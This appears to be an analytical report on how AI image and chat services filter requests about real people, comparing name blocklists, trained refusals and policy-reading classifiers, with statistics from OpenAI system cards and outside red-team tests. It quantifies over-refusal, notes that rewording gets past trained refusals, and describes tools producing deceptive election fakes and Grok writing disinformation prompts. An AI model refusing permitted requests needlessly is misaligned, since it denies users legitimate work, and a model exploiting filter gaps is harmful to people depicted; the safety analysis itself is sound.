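OpenAI's March 2025 tests of its GPT-4o image generator separate the effect of the chat model's trained refusals from that of the surrounding classifiers. OpenAI first ran the system with only its prompt and output checks, then let the chat model refuse requests as well.

| Test set | Safe, checks only | Safe, with chat refusals | Correctly accepted, checks only | Correctly accepted, with chat refusals |
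|---|---|---|---|---|
| External red-teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red-teaming | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Adding the chat model to the other checks reduced unsafe results on the red-teamers' conversations from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The chat model stopped about a third of the unsafe results that the other checks missed, and refused about one in eleven of the permitted requests that those checks would have accepted.

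On realistic prompts, the safe share rose by 0.3 percentage points and the accepted share fell by the same amount, so both the benefit and the drawback were much smaller in ordinary use. An added layer that can only refuse cannot correct another layer's false positives.

Companies sometimes accept more wrongful refusals in order to miss fewer real cases. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic photographs of children, so it trained a classifier to recognise them and to treat unclear cases as children. The classifier found 97% of the realistic images of children in a test set, but about one in five of the images it labelled that way were mislabelled. OpenAI warned that it might mistake young-looking adults for children, in which case the service could refuse to edit those adults' photographs of themselves.

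### When violations are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 violate its policy. Its safeguard has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Violating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Refused | 950 | 49,995 |
| Allowed | 50 | 9,949,005 |

The service makes about 50,000 wrong refusals to catch 950 violations, or 53 for each one. In general, if π is the share of requests that violate the policy, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of refusals that are correct is

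rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

In this example, about 1.9% of refusals are correct. Perfect recall would catch only 50 more violations, while halving the false-positive rate would prevent about 25,000 refusals of permitted requests. For half the refusals to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but that would still mean 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million requests.

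Whether 53 wrong refusals are too many depends on the harm being prevented. That many may be acceptable to stop one serious attempt to make a weapon, but not to stop one unflattering cartoon of a senator.

The average also doesn't show who gets refused. Suppose biologists make 100,000 of the permitted requests and the safeguard wrongly refuses 30% of them, compared with 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is still about 0.5%, and most other users would think the safeguard worked well, but biologists receive 60% of the wrong refusals while making only 1% of the requests.

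### Who pays for a mistake, and who can find it

Refusing a harmless request hurts the user, but companies seldom face lawsuits or bad publicity for it. They do face them when a safeguard misses a violation, which usually hurts the person in the faked photo, who may find out only after the picture has spread. This gives companies a reason to block too much. Techdirt suggests that blocking names may be the cheapest way for an AI company to avoid nuisance legal threats, but doubts that it can work for long.

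| Mistake | Who bears it | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT blocks a name | People with that name, and users who mention them | An error without a reason | Complain to OpenAI or seek publicity |
| C4 loses a harmless page | The writer, and later users of the models | Nothing | Very little |
| A chatbot refuses an election question | Voters | A standard message | Look elsewhere |
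| A trained model refuses a harmless request | Users whose subject sounds dangerous | A refusal, sometimes with an explanation | Reword the request |

Many trained refusals have the advantage that users can sometimes get past them by rewording the request. Zhou and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse one version of a harmless question and answer another. Rewording helps less when software makes the request, and Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop an entire automated chain of research steps. It also doesn't help people whose names are blocked, such as David Mayer, because they cannot reasonably change their names.

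A wrong entry on a list is easier to prove than a bias in a trained model. Anyone can type a name and watch the app fail, and the public found six entries in a few days of experiments. To show that a model refuses too many questions about biology, researchers need many prompts, repeated trials and agreement on what is harmless. But users can find a list's entries only by guessing, and proving a mistake doesn't oblige the company to fix it. OpenAI unblocked David Mayer within days of the story spreading, but Turley said the company had never contacted him.

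Zittrain wants companies to disclose interventions like these, and points to Lumen, a public database of legal demands to remove results from Google Search. Lumen doesn't yet cover privacy demands, because publishing them raises problems of its own. A public blocklist would likewise draw attention to people who had asked for privacy. A company could avoid this by privately telling each person that their name is on the list and why. Zittrain learned why his own name was listed only because he asked OpenAI while writing about it.

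## What each approach costs to maintain

After launching a safeguard, companies must keep paying to add new cases, update it as the world changes, run the check, and explain or audit its decisions. An approach can be cheap for one of these tasks and expensive for another.

| Cost | List of names | Trained refusal | Classifier that reads a written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a case | An entry for each form of the name | New examples, retraining and tests | A new sentence in the policy, and tests |
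| Keeping up | Someone has to notice every new name | Little work for new names, much more when the policy changes | Little work for new names, and quick policy changes |
| Running the check | Almost free | Low to moderate | Often high |
| Explaining a decision | Find the entry and the reason for it | Study the model's behaviour | Read the model's reasoning, which may be wrong |

### How names get onto a list

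Adding a name to a blocklist takes seconds, but finding out which names belong there is harder, and companies often leave that to other people. ChatGPT's blocked names came largely from privacy requests and false claims the chatbot kept making. Midjourney blocked candidates' names in 2024 because of elections, and Stability AI probably did the same.

In March 2025, OpenAI introduced a formal way for public figures to opt out of its new image generator. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at the company, explained in a post quoted by BGR that OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it offered the opt-out list to anyone its models could depict. OpenAI therefore did not have to keep its own list of public figures, but each of them had to learn about the opt-out and use it. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether people would rush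 to opt out. About two weeks later, and a few weeks before an Australian election, UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, observed that the country's politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could.

After OpenAI launched its video app Sora on 30 September 2025, users made videos of dead public figures without their families' consent, and some requests to block such videos came only after the harm was done. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things. OpenAI paused all videos of King in mid-October, and TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that the company acted only after his estate asked.

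In a joint statement with Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, OpenAI said that representatives of other public figures could make the same request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, found it unclear who would qualify and whether each family would have to apply separately. According to TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI*, a spokeswoman said the offer was for people who had died recently. King died in 1968, so he would not have qualified.

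The pause protected only King, and videos of Bob Ross and Michael Jackson stayed on Sora. A rule against showing real people committing invented crimes would have stopped the grocery store video and similar videos of anyone else, without a request from each family. It would also have permitted the historical uses that OpenAI wanted to allow on free speech grounds.

Under Sora's original copyright policy, owners of fictional characters also had to apply for protection. They had to name specific characters or report particular videos, and could not ask OpenAI to block everything they owned, according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). A studio with 500 characters might have had to list all 500. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that Disney opted out. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore*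 quotes the head of the Motion Picture Association, who said that OpenAI, not the owners, was responsible for preventing infringement.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that owners would opt in instead. The company then needed a list of permitted characters, and users who asked for a character missing from it would get a refusal instead of a video. This would better protect owners who did nothing, but string matching could not enforce it, because the software had to recognise any character whose owner had not given permission, including characters that nobody had reported.

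### People who never ask

Famous people often have someone to make requests on their behalf. Two talent agencies, whose clients include Scarlett Johansson and Greta Gerwig, opted their clients out of Sora 2, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* reports that Cranston had the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA when he pressured OpenAI. King's estate had money and a well-known name.

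The schoolteacher has no agent, union or estate. She may never have heard of the opt-out, and she has little reason to look for it until someone makes a fake picture of her. Cartoon Brew raises the same concern about freelancers and small studios, because users could copy their characters unless the owners opted out.

A blocklist that adds names only on request mostly protects people who are well informed and well represented. When a name is missing, the list's owner can't tell whether the person is happy to appear in generated images or doesn't know about the list.

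### How a list loses coverage

A list can become incomplete even if its owner changes nothing. If Zoë Marsh's name has four common forms and people write each in six scripts, she needs 24 entries. A new title or nickname would add six more. If everyone on the list needed 24 entries, Azure's limit of 10,000 terms would leave room for only 416 people.

Other people become famous, as Tim Walz did when he became Kamala Harris's running mate in August 2024. The effect of new names is easy to calculate with some assumed figures. Suppose c, the share of violating requests that refer to someone on the list, starts at 60%. Each month, 3% of violating requests shift from existing targets to people who have just become prominent. The owner adds names that account for a share u of these new requests. After t months, the coverage is:

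c(t) = u + (0.60 − u) × 0.97ᵗ.

| Months | No new entries (u = 0) | Entries for a fifth of new requests (u = 20%) | Entries for half of new requests (u = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 50% | 53% | 58% |
| 12 | 42% | 48% | 57% |
| 24 | 29% | 39% | 55% |

If the filter recognises 90% of the requests that refer to a listed person, its recall falls from 54% to 26% after two years without new entries. In the long run, however good the original list was, coverage approaches the share of new requests that refer to people the owner adds. If the owner adds only people who complain, and they account for a fifth of new requests, coverage will eventually fall to about 20%.

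Real changes are less gradual, because an election or a scandal can make someone a target overnight. If the owner updates the list once a week, adding a new name takes three and a half days on average, even if the staff notice it immediately. A faked photo can spread widely in that time. A learned rule against faked arrest photos should lose much less coverage, because it doesn't depend on who is famous.

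Owners also have to remove entries. Politicians leave office, and people who opted out may change their minds. Some legal rights also expire. In California, heirs control a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death, according to WBHM. To know when to remove an entry, the owner needs to record, alongside each name, who asked for it to be blocked, why, and when to review it.

### China's keyword library and test questions

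China has set numerical targets for some of this work. Its national standard for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published an English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard requires services to check what users enter with keywords, classification models and other means. An appendix gives the details:

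| What the company maintains | Minimum size | What it covers | Minimum update interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 17 risks, including subversion, pornography and discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions that test generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks in the standard | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks as the keyword library | Monthly |
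| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and gender and health | Monthly |

The appendix is "for reference", and Chinese law treats this type of standard as recommended. Companies still have good reason to follow the figures, because the standard supports the government's registration of AI services. An earlier version, translated by CSET, listed the keyword library and question banks among the numbered requirements in its main text. According to CSET's introduction, it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced.

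To test refusals, assessors draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is meant to refuse and at most 5% of those it is meant to answer. These limits, effectively a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate, allow 15 mistakes in each set of 300. With a sample of that size, a model that would refuse only 93% of all the questions it is meant to refuse would still pass the first test by chance about one time in ten.

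It is hard to pass both tests with crude keyword blocking, because one test consists of questions the model should answer. A company could catch many forbidden political requests by blocking every mention of the political system, but its model would then fail that test.

The keyword library also has to cover only 17 of the 31 risks, and unauthorised use of a person's likeness is not among them. The bank for testing generated content, however, must include at least 20 questions about that risk. A Chinese service could therefore meet the keyword targets without listing anyone's name to protect their likeness, but it would need some other way to pass the tests.

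### Changing a trained refusal

If the image service extends its ban on faked photos to people who have died, its engineers have to rewrite the policy and decide how it applies to history lessons and satire. They then have to find and correct the training examples whose labels are now wrong, add new examples, retrain the model and test it.

Labelling can take a lot of time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of traditional safety classifiers curate thousands of examples by hand. The Chinese standard also requires a second person to approve every safety label. Assuming 5,000 examples and one minute per person for each, two people would spend about 167 hours in total. Difficult cases would take longer.

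Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, reduce this work by labelling facts about an image instead of whether it breaks a policy. Three models record details such as whether the image contains a real weapon or has a medical context, and the majority answer counts. The three agreed on 97.5% of about 476,000 details. A simple program then applies the policy:

z = f(A),

where A is the set of recorded facts, f is the policy written as a rule, and z is the decision to block or allow. When the policy changes, the researchers only have to change f and run the program again. For the image service, the recorded facts might include whether a picture looks like a photograph and whether it shows a real person. If nobody had recorded whether the person was dead, though, someone would have to go back through the pictures to find out.

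Retraining can change a model's answer to any request, so engineers need regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. These tests have to cover a wide range of harmful and harmless requests, because a model newly trained to refuse faked photos of dead people might also start refusing genuine history questions. Adding a name to a blocklist can only affect requests that match it, so the list's owner can search old requests to see what the filter would now block. The Chinese standard requires companies to repeat their safety assessment after every important model update.

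Running a trained safeguard also costs money, though the cost can fall quickly, as it did between the two generations of Anthropic's classifiers.

### Policies that a model reads each time

Some newer classifiers take the policy as input each time they check something. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, reasons about whether a piece of text breaks the policy it is given and returns a verdict. To extend the ban on faked photos to requests about dead people, the image service could add a sentence to the policy, and the change would apply to the next request. This is about as fast as editing a list, although the service should still test the new wording first.

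OpenAI developed the approach for its own products with a tool called Safety Reasoner, which it used for image generation and Sora 2. It often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the actual risks. Reasoning about every case takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner checks.

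OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of the test items, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. Because one mistake made the whole item count as wrong, accuracy on a single policy must have been higher. It would be about 86% if each item had five policies and the errors were independent. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better, so the faster method may be less accurate for difficult risks.

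Policies with exceptions are much harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules each one broke. The simplest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the rules through an invented framework that the model had to learn from the policy. The table shows how often the models identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

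| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The conversations broke about six rules each on average, and a service that only decides whether to block something doesn't have to find all six. The results still matter for maintenance because companies often change a policy by adding an exception, such as one for satire. Checking one rule at a time made gpt-oss-safeguard much better at handling exceptions, but a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 checks. The models also made some of the mistakes associated with blocklists. They reacted to keywords and sometimes treated a statement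 that the chatbot had quoted or rejected as its own view.

Results on a developer's own tests may not carry over to other policies. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a small model that reads user-written policies and can skip writing out its reasoning to save time. The model had the best average score in its developers' tests, but on SafePyramid it found the right set of rules in only 6.5% of the simplest cases, even when it checked one rule at a time. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the rules in its developers' benchmark were about style, such as never using emojis.

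Image classifiers also have trouble adapting when a policy changes. Song and colleagues tested models on 265 images, each paired with several policies, so that the same image could be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. The policy-shift score measures how well a model changes its classification when the correct answer changes.

| Model | Accuracy | Policy-shift score | Time per check |
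|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5 | 0.13 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B, without reasoning | 60.2% | 18.6 | 0.12 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with reasoning | 67.2% | 29.8 | 13.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0% | Not measured | Not measured |

Although Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 are specialised safety classifiers, they did about as well as guessing and mostly gave the same verdict regardless of the policy. Reasoning made Qwen3.5 more accurate, but each check took about 110 times as long.

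PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained for this task, was both fast and accurate. Part of its training used pairs of policies for the same image, one that blocks the image (q⁺) and one that allows it (q⁻). With s for the model's score in favour of blocking and m for the required gap, the loss for each pair is:

loss = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)]).

If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the gap between the scores is at least 1, so the model can't do well by giving an image the same score under every policy.

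Training PolicyShiftGuard took thousands of examples and didn't fully prepare it for new policies. The model was 86.3% accurate on the kinds of policy used in training but 69.9% accurate on new kinds, where Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 78.3%. A company using PolicyShiftGuard could edit a policy immediately, but might still have to retrain the model if the new policy differed too much from the old ones.

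This approach is also poorly suited to long lists of names. If each name took three tokens, an opt-out list of 10,000 names would add 30,000 tokens to every check. By comparison, the conversation and policy together averaged 4,300 tokens in the hardest SafePyramid cases. String matching could search the same list with almost no computation.

Written reasoning gives auditors more to examine than a score alone, and it can help a developer find an unclear sentence in the policy. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy, so auditors have to check the reasoning against the policy. To reproduce a decision months later, they also need the exact policy text and model version used to make it, because the company may have changed both.

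## How deployed systems combine the two

OpenAI has used most of the methods described so far to handle pictures of public figures. Between 2023 and 2026 it moved from blocking pictures of these people to judging each picture by its effect on them, but it still needs lists for part of this task.

### From the person to the picture

OpenAI used a blocklist, name rewriting and a check on finished images to enforce a single rule in DALL·E 3 against pictures of public figures. Greene and colleagues note that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests to depict candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. The figure doesn't show how much harm the rule prevented, because a rejected request for a harmless campaign poster counted the same as one for a faked arrest photo.

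In March 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule against requests for public figures by name for its GPT-4o image generator. It began treating adult public figures like any other adults whose photographs users upload for editing. A user could now ask for a senator by name, and the system would refuse only if the picture broke another rule. OpenAI wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* described the change as a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing real-world harm.

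Some rules still depended on identity. OpenAI continued to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, refused requests for the style of a living artist, and let public figures opt out.

For everyone else, the new rule is harder to apply, because the system has to decide whether a picture of Zoë Marsh in handcuffs is satire or a fake, while the old rule only required it to recognise her. OpenAI divided this work between three layers. The chat model could decline to start the image generator, classifiers could then block the prompt, and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's policies checked the finished picture. In OpenAI's tests, the chat model's refusals stopped some additional violations but also blocked many permitted requests.

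OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released that April, describes a larger role for the reasoning model. Classifiers still check the request first. The reasoning model then checks all the text and images that go into the generator and the picture it produces.

In September, OpenAI described the first step for Images 2.5 as a policy check by a language model instead of a classifier. The system also analyses uploaded images together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. A photograph of the schoolteacher is harmless, and so is a request to show an invented person under arrest, so the system can detect the violation only by considering the image and the prompt together.

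Because the reasoning model works from policies, OpenAI can extend it to new kinds of harm. Before releasing Images 2.0, the company tested whether the image model could draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of them could. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had the reasoning model apply it to every input and output. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for biological misuse, which can catch patterns that a check on one image would miss, and suspends some accounts.

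### How much a second layer adds

In April 2026, OpenAI measured how well the prompt and image layers of Images 2.0 work together. It used 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. A grading model judged ten times whether each image broke the policy, and OpenAI used the consensus as the verdict. It then checked which layers would have caught each violating image.

OpenAI tested a standard mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. Thinking mode produced so few violating images that the company ran the same prompts again to collect more.

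| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Expected if the layers' errors were independent | 97.1% | 87.9% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |

The expected figures are not OpenAI's. If two layers have recall r₁ and r₂, and a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, then:

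Combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

In standard mode, the prompt layer misses 22.8% of the violating images and the image layer misses 12.7%. If the layers missed images independently, both would miss 2.9% of them (22.8% of 12.7%), for a combined recall of 97.1%. The same calculation gives 87.9% for thinking mode.

The actual results are 1 point and 0.4 points lower, so the layers missed the same images slightly more often than chance would predict. If the prompt layer had caught only images that the image layer also caught, combined recall in standard mode would have stayed at 87.3%.

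In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 violating images. The prompt layer caught 60 of those (69%), compared with 78% of the images that the image layer caught. An image that one layer misses is therefore a little more likely to be missed by the other. In thinking mode, the prompt layer caught 46% of the images that the image layer missed and 48% of those it caught, a difference that could easily be chance.

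This is good evidence for putting checks in different places. Checks on the prompt and on the picture probably make different mistakes, because a prompt can reveal an intention that doesn't show in the picture, and a picture can contain a likeness that isn't mentioned in the prompt. A second name filter would probably add much less, because the same description of the senator would get past both filters.

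But near-independence on average can hide a high miss rate for one kind of image. Suppose 30 of the 685 violating images were faked photos of private people, and 20 of the 27 misses were among them. The system would miss two-thirds of these photos while catching 96.1% of violations overall.

The grader may also miss some of the same kinds of violations as the layers. If it wrongly judges an image to be safe, that image never enters the set of 685, so the test cannot count it as a miss. Leaving out violations that all three models fail to recognise would make the safeguards look more effective, and their errors more independent, than they are.

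Thinking mode's lower recall doesn't mean that users saw more violating images. The share of prompts that leads to one is

v × (1 − R),

where v is the share of generated images that violate the policy and R is combined recall. This gives about 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model with safe completion, so it turned many forbidden requests into harmless pictures before the filters had anything to catch. The violating images that remained were probably the less obvious ones, which would explain why the filters missed a larger share.

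If the two layers make unrelated errors, together they wrongly block more permitted requests than either would alone. For example, if each wrongly blocked 1% of them, the two together would block 1.99%. OpenAI published scores for over-refusal (the blocking of harmless requests) for its 2025 image generator. Its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 show how much protection the layers add but give no over-refusal scores.

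### The September results

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 in a similar way, separating cases where the model made a safe picture from those where the safeguards blocked the request. The table gives some results for Sunburst, one of the two 2.5 models. Recall is the number of blocked cases divided by the number either blocked or shown as unsafe, so it is only a rough estimate.

| Kind of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Approximate recall | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
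|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% | 2.45% |
| Other, including fabricated depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% | 2.08% |

Whether the system relies more on the model or on the safeguards depends on the subject. The safeguards blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts. For political prompts, the model usually made a picture that OpenAI considered safe, which left much less for the safeguards to block.

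None of the improvements in the rate of unsafe pictures was statistically significant. The political percentages are consistent with one unsafe picture from Sunburst, two from Flare (the other 2.5 model), and three from Images 2.0, out of about 280 prompts. These counts are too small to tell which system is safest.

The comparison between models is fair because they all received the same prompts, but the percentages may not hold outside this test. Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 0.87% of the prompts in April's standard-mode test and 1.64% in September's, probably because the prompts, grading or settings changed. OpenAI says that the labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to this fixed set of adversarial prompts and the configurations it tested.

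A fixed test also can't include requests that its designers haven't thought of. If users start making a new kind of fake in October, September's score doesn't cover it. And OpenAI counts a picture as unsafe only if it breaks OpenAI's policy, so the test doesn't measure whether the policy allows too much.

### Fake election pictures without a politician

Outside testers can choose their own prompts and definition of failure. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six image generators in spring 2026 and again that October. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, discusses the first round in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The team based its prompts on false claims that recur in American elections. Every tool made some deceptive pictures, many of them convincing.

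Several of these pictures showed no public figure. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo about ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. A list of politicians would not catch these, because nothing in the request or the picture needs to match a name, so the safeguard has to recognise the deception.

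In the second round, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement at only one company, OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that two tools had become easier to misuse and the rest had changed little.

| Tool | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Made cartoons instead |
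| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | More realistic pictures, with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| Three other tools | Made fake election material | Little change |

These results show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. Some changes between rounds may be random. Greene and colleagues found that OpenAI's decisions on identical prompts varied from week to week, so one refusal in April and one success in October are weak evidence of a change in policy.

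The improvement at OpenAI matches a change the company announced. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that may discourage voting, now produce cartoons instead of photorealistic images. This is a concept-level rule that usually changes the picture instead of refusing the request. The user can still illustrate an article about ballot fraud, but is less likely to produce something that others mistake for evidence. Someone who needs a realistic reconstruction for a documentary is worse off, though less so than with a refusal.

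Even within one product, the response could depend on which model handled the request. In the spring, a slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was labeled fictional, while the fast version would make one without the label. By October, the slow version refused and the fast one produced a cartoon instead. Ahmed argues that companies should apply the same safeguards in every mode.

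Ahmed also criticises refusals that leave most of the fake intact. Runway, for example, produced a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. He found that another tool could easily reverse the substitution. Safe completion has a similar weakness when the safe part of a picture is nearly all a deceiver needs, and Ahmed thinks an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

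Another outside test gave a much worse result for OpenAI. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new image generator made pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. OpenAI's own figure for political prompts, 0.35%, is not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policy and got past its safeguards, while NewsGuard counted pictures that spread a falsehood.

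The cartoon rule might not stop an embarrassing fake of a candidate either. It covers election interference and attempts to discourage voting, and such a fake may involve neither. Since 2025, the candidate's name alone has not been enough to trigger a refusal.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) got misleading pictures in 41% of its tests on four tools, but ChatGPT produced them only for voting scenes. By October 2026, ChatGPT handled voting scenes better but had apparently become much more willing to make damaging pictures of candidates. The 2024 and 2026 tests used different prompts, so they cannot show which system was safer overall.

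### Fifteen people at a protest

The Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, ran a test in October 2025 that isolates the effect of identity. As CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) explains, its researchers asked six image and video tools to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. CJR gives these results:

| Tool | Pictures or videos of the fifteen figures |
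|---|---|
| Grok | Allowed all of them |
| Meta AI | Refused only Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT | Allowed about half |
| Gemini | Allowed Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo, among those CJR names |
| Sora | Allowed none without the person's consent feature |

The scene was essentially the same each time, so a rule based only on the scene should have treated all fifteen alike. When a tool allows some people and refuses others, either identity or chance has affected the decision. Meta AI refused only once, which looks like the result of a rule about one person. ChatGPT's mixed results could reflect opt-outs, differences in the model's assessment of political risk, or inconsistency, and testing one scene per person is not enough to determine which.

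The test also measures failure differently from the Brennan Center's. A picture of a politician at a protest might be harmless, since politicians do attend protests. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, many of ChatGPT's refusals may have been over-blocking. Grok and Meta AI both generated pictures of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but the likeness was poor. Better training data could improve the likeness without any change in the safeguards.

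Google's Gemini was among the most restrictive tools in the Tow Center's tests until that October, when it got a new image model and began to allow realistic pictures of several very famous people. OpenAI had made much the same change in March.

At xAI, the problem was a gap in a list of banned concepts. Norden told Hendrix that most chatbots refused when the Brennan Center asked them to write a large set of prompts for misleading election images. Grok wrote the prompts, warning that some might cause civil unrest but noting that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Norden thinks this explanation came from xAI's published instructions, which ban activities such as helping with nuclear weapons. In a later test, Grok still complied but no longer gave the explanation.

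Written policies are a poor guide to what a tool will do. According to Michigan Public (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio all prohibited misleading content. Midjourney still made misleading pictures of candidates in the group's tests, despite its policy.

Meta's Muse Image model took a different approach in July 2026, identifying people by their Instagram accounts. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that users could tag any adult's public account to put that person in a picture. People who objected had to opt out, and Meta did not notify them when someone used their likeness. An account identifies one person, so an opt-out list of accounts avoids confusing people who share a name. But the schoolteacher's likeness would be available by default if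 her account were public.

### What lists still do

OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe learned checks at every stage and mention no blocklist of names. The company may still use lists, however. An opt-out, for example, requires a record of who has opted out.

**Opt-outs.** An opt-out list records who has opted out, and learned models can help determine whether a request or picture concerns someone on it. Suppose Senator Zoë Marsh opts out. A string match can find her name in a request, and a language model can then judge whether the user means the senator or someone else with the same name. If the user describes her without naming her, a face check can compare the finished picture with a stored photograph.

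A court order, complaint or privacy request usually concerns a particular person, work or statement. The company may have to act by a deadline and later prove that it did. A dated blocklist entry with the reason attached suits this better than retraining a model.

A blocklist entry can include more than a name. In Brian Hood's case, a newer system could also store the false claim about him and have a language model check whether an answer repeats it. This would cost more to run and would sometimes miss a paraphrase, but the chatbot could still mention Hood.

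Copyright complaints often work similarly. eWeek suggests that blocking specified characters in Sora may be easier than removing them from the training data afterwards. A studio can identify its character precisely, even when the AI company cannot give a general definition of copyright infringement.

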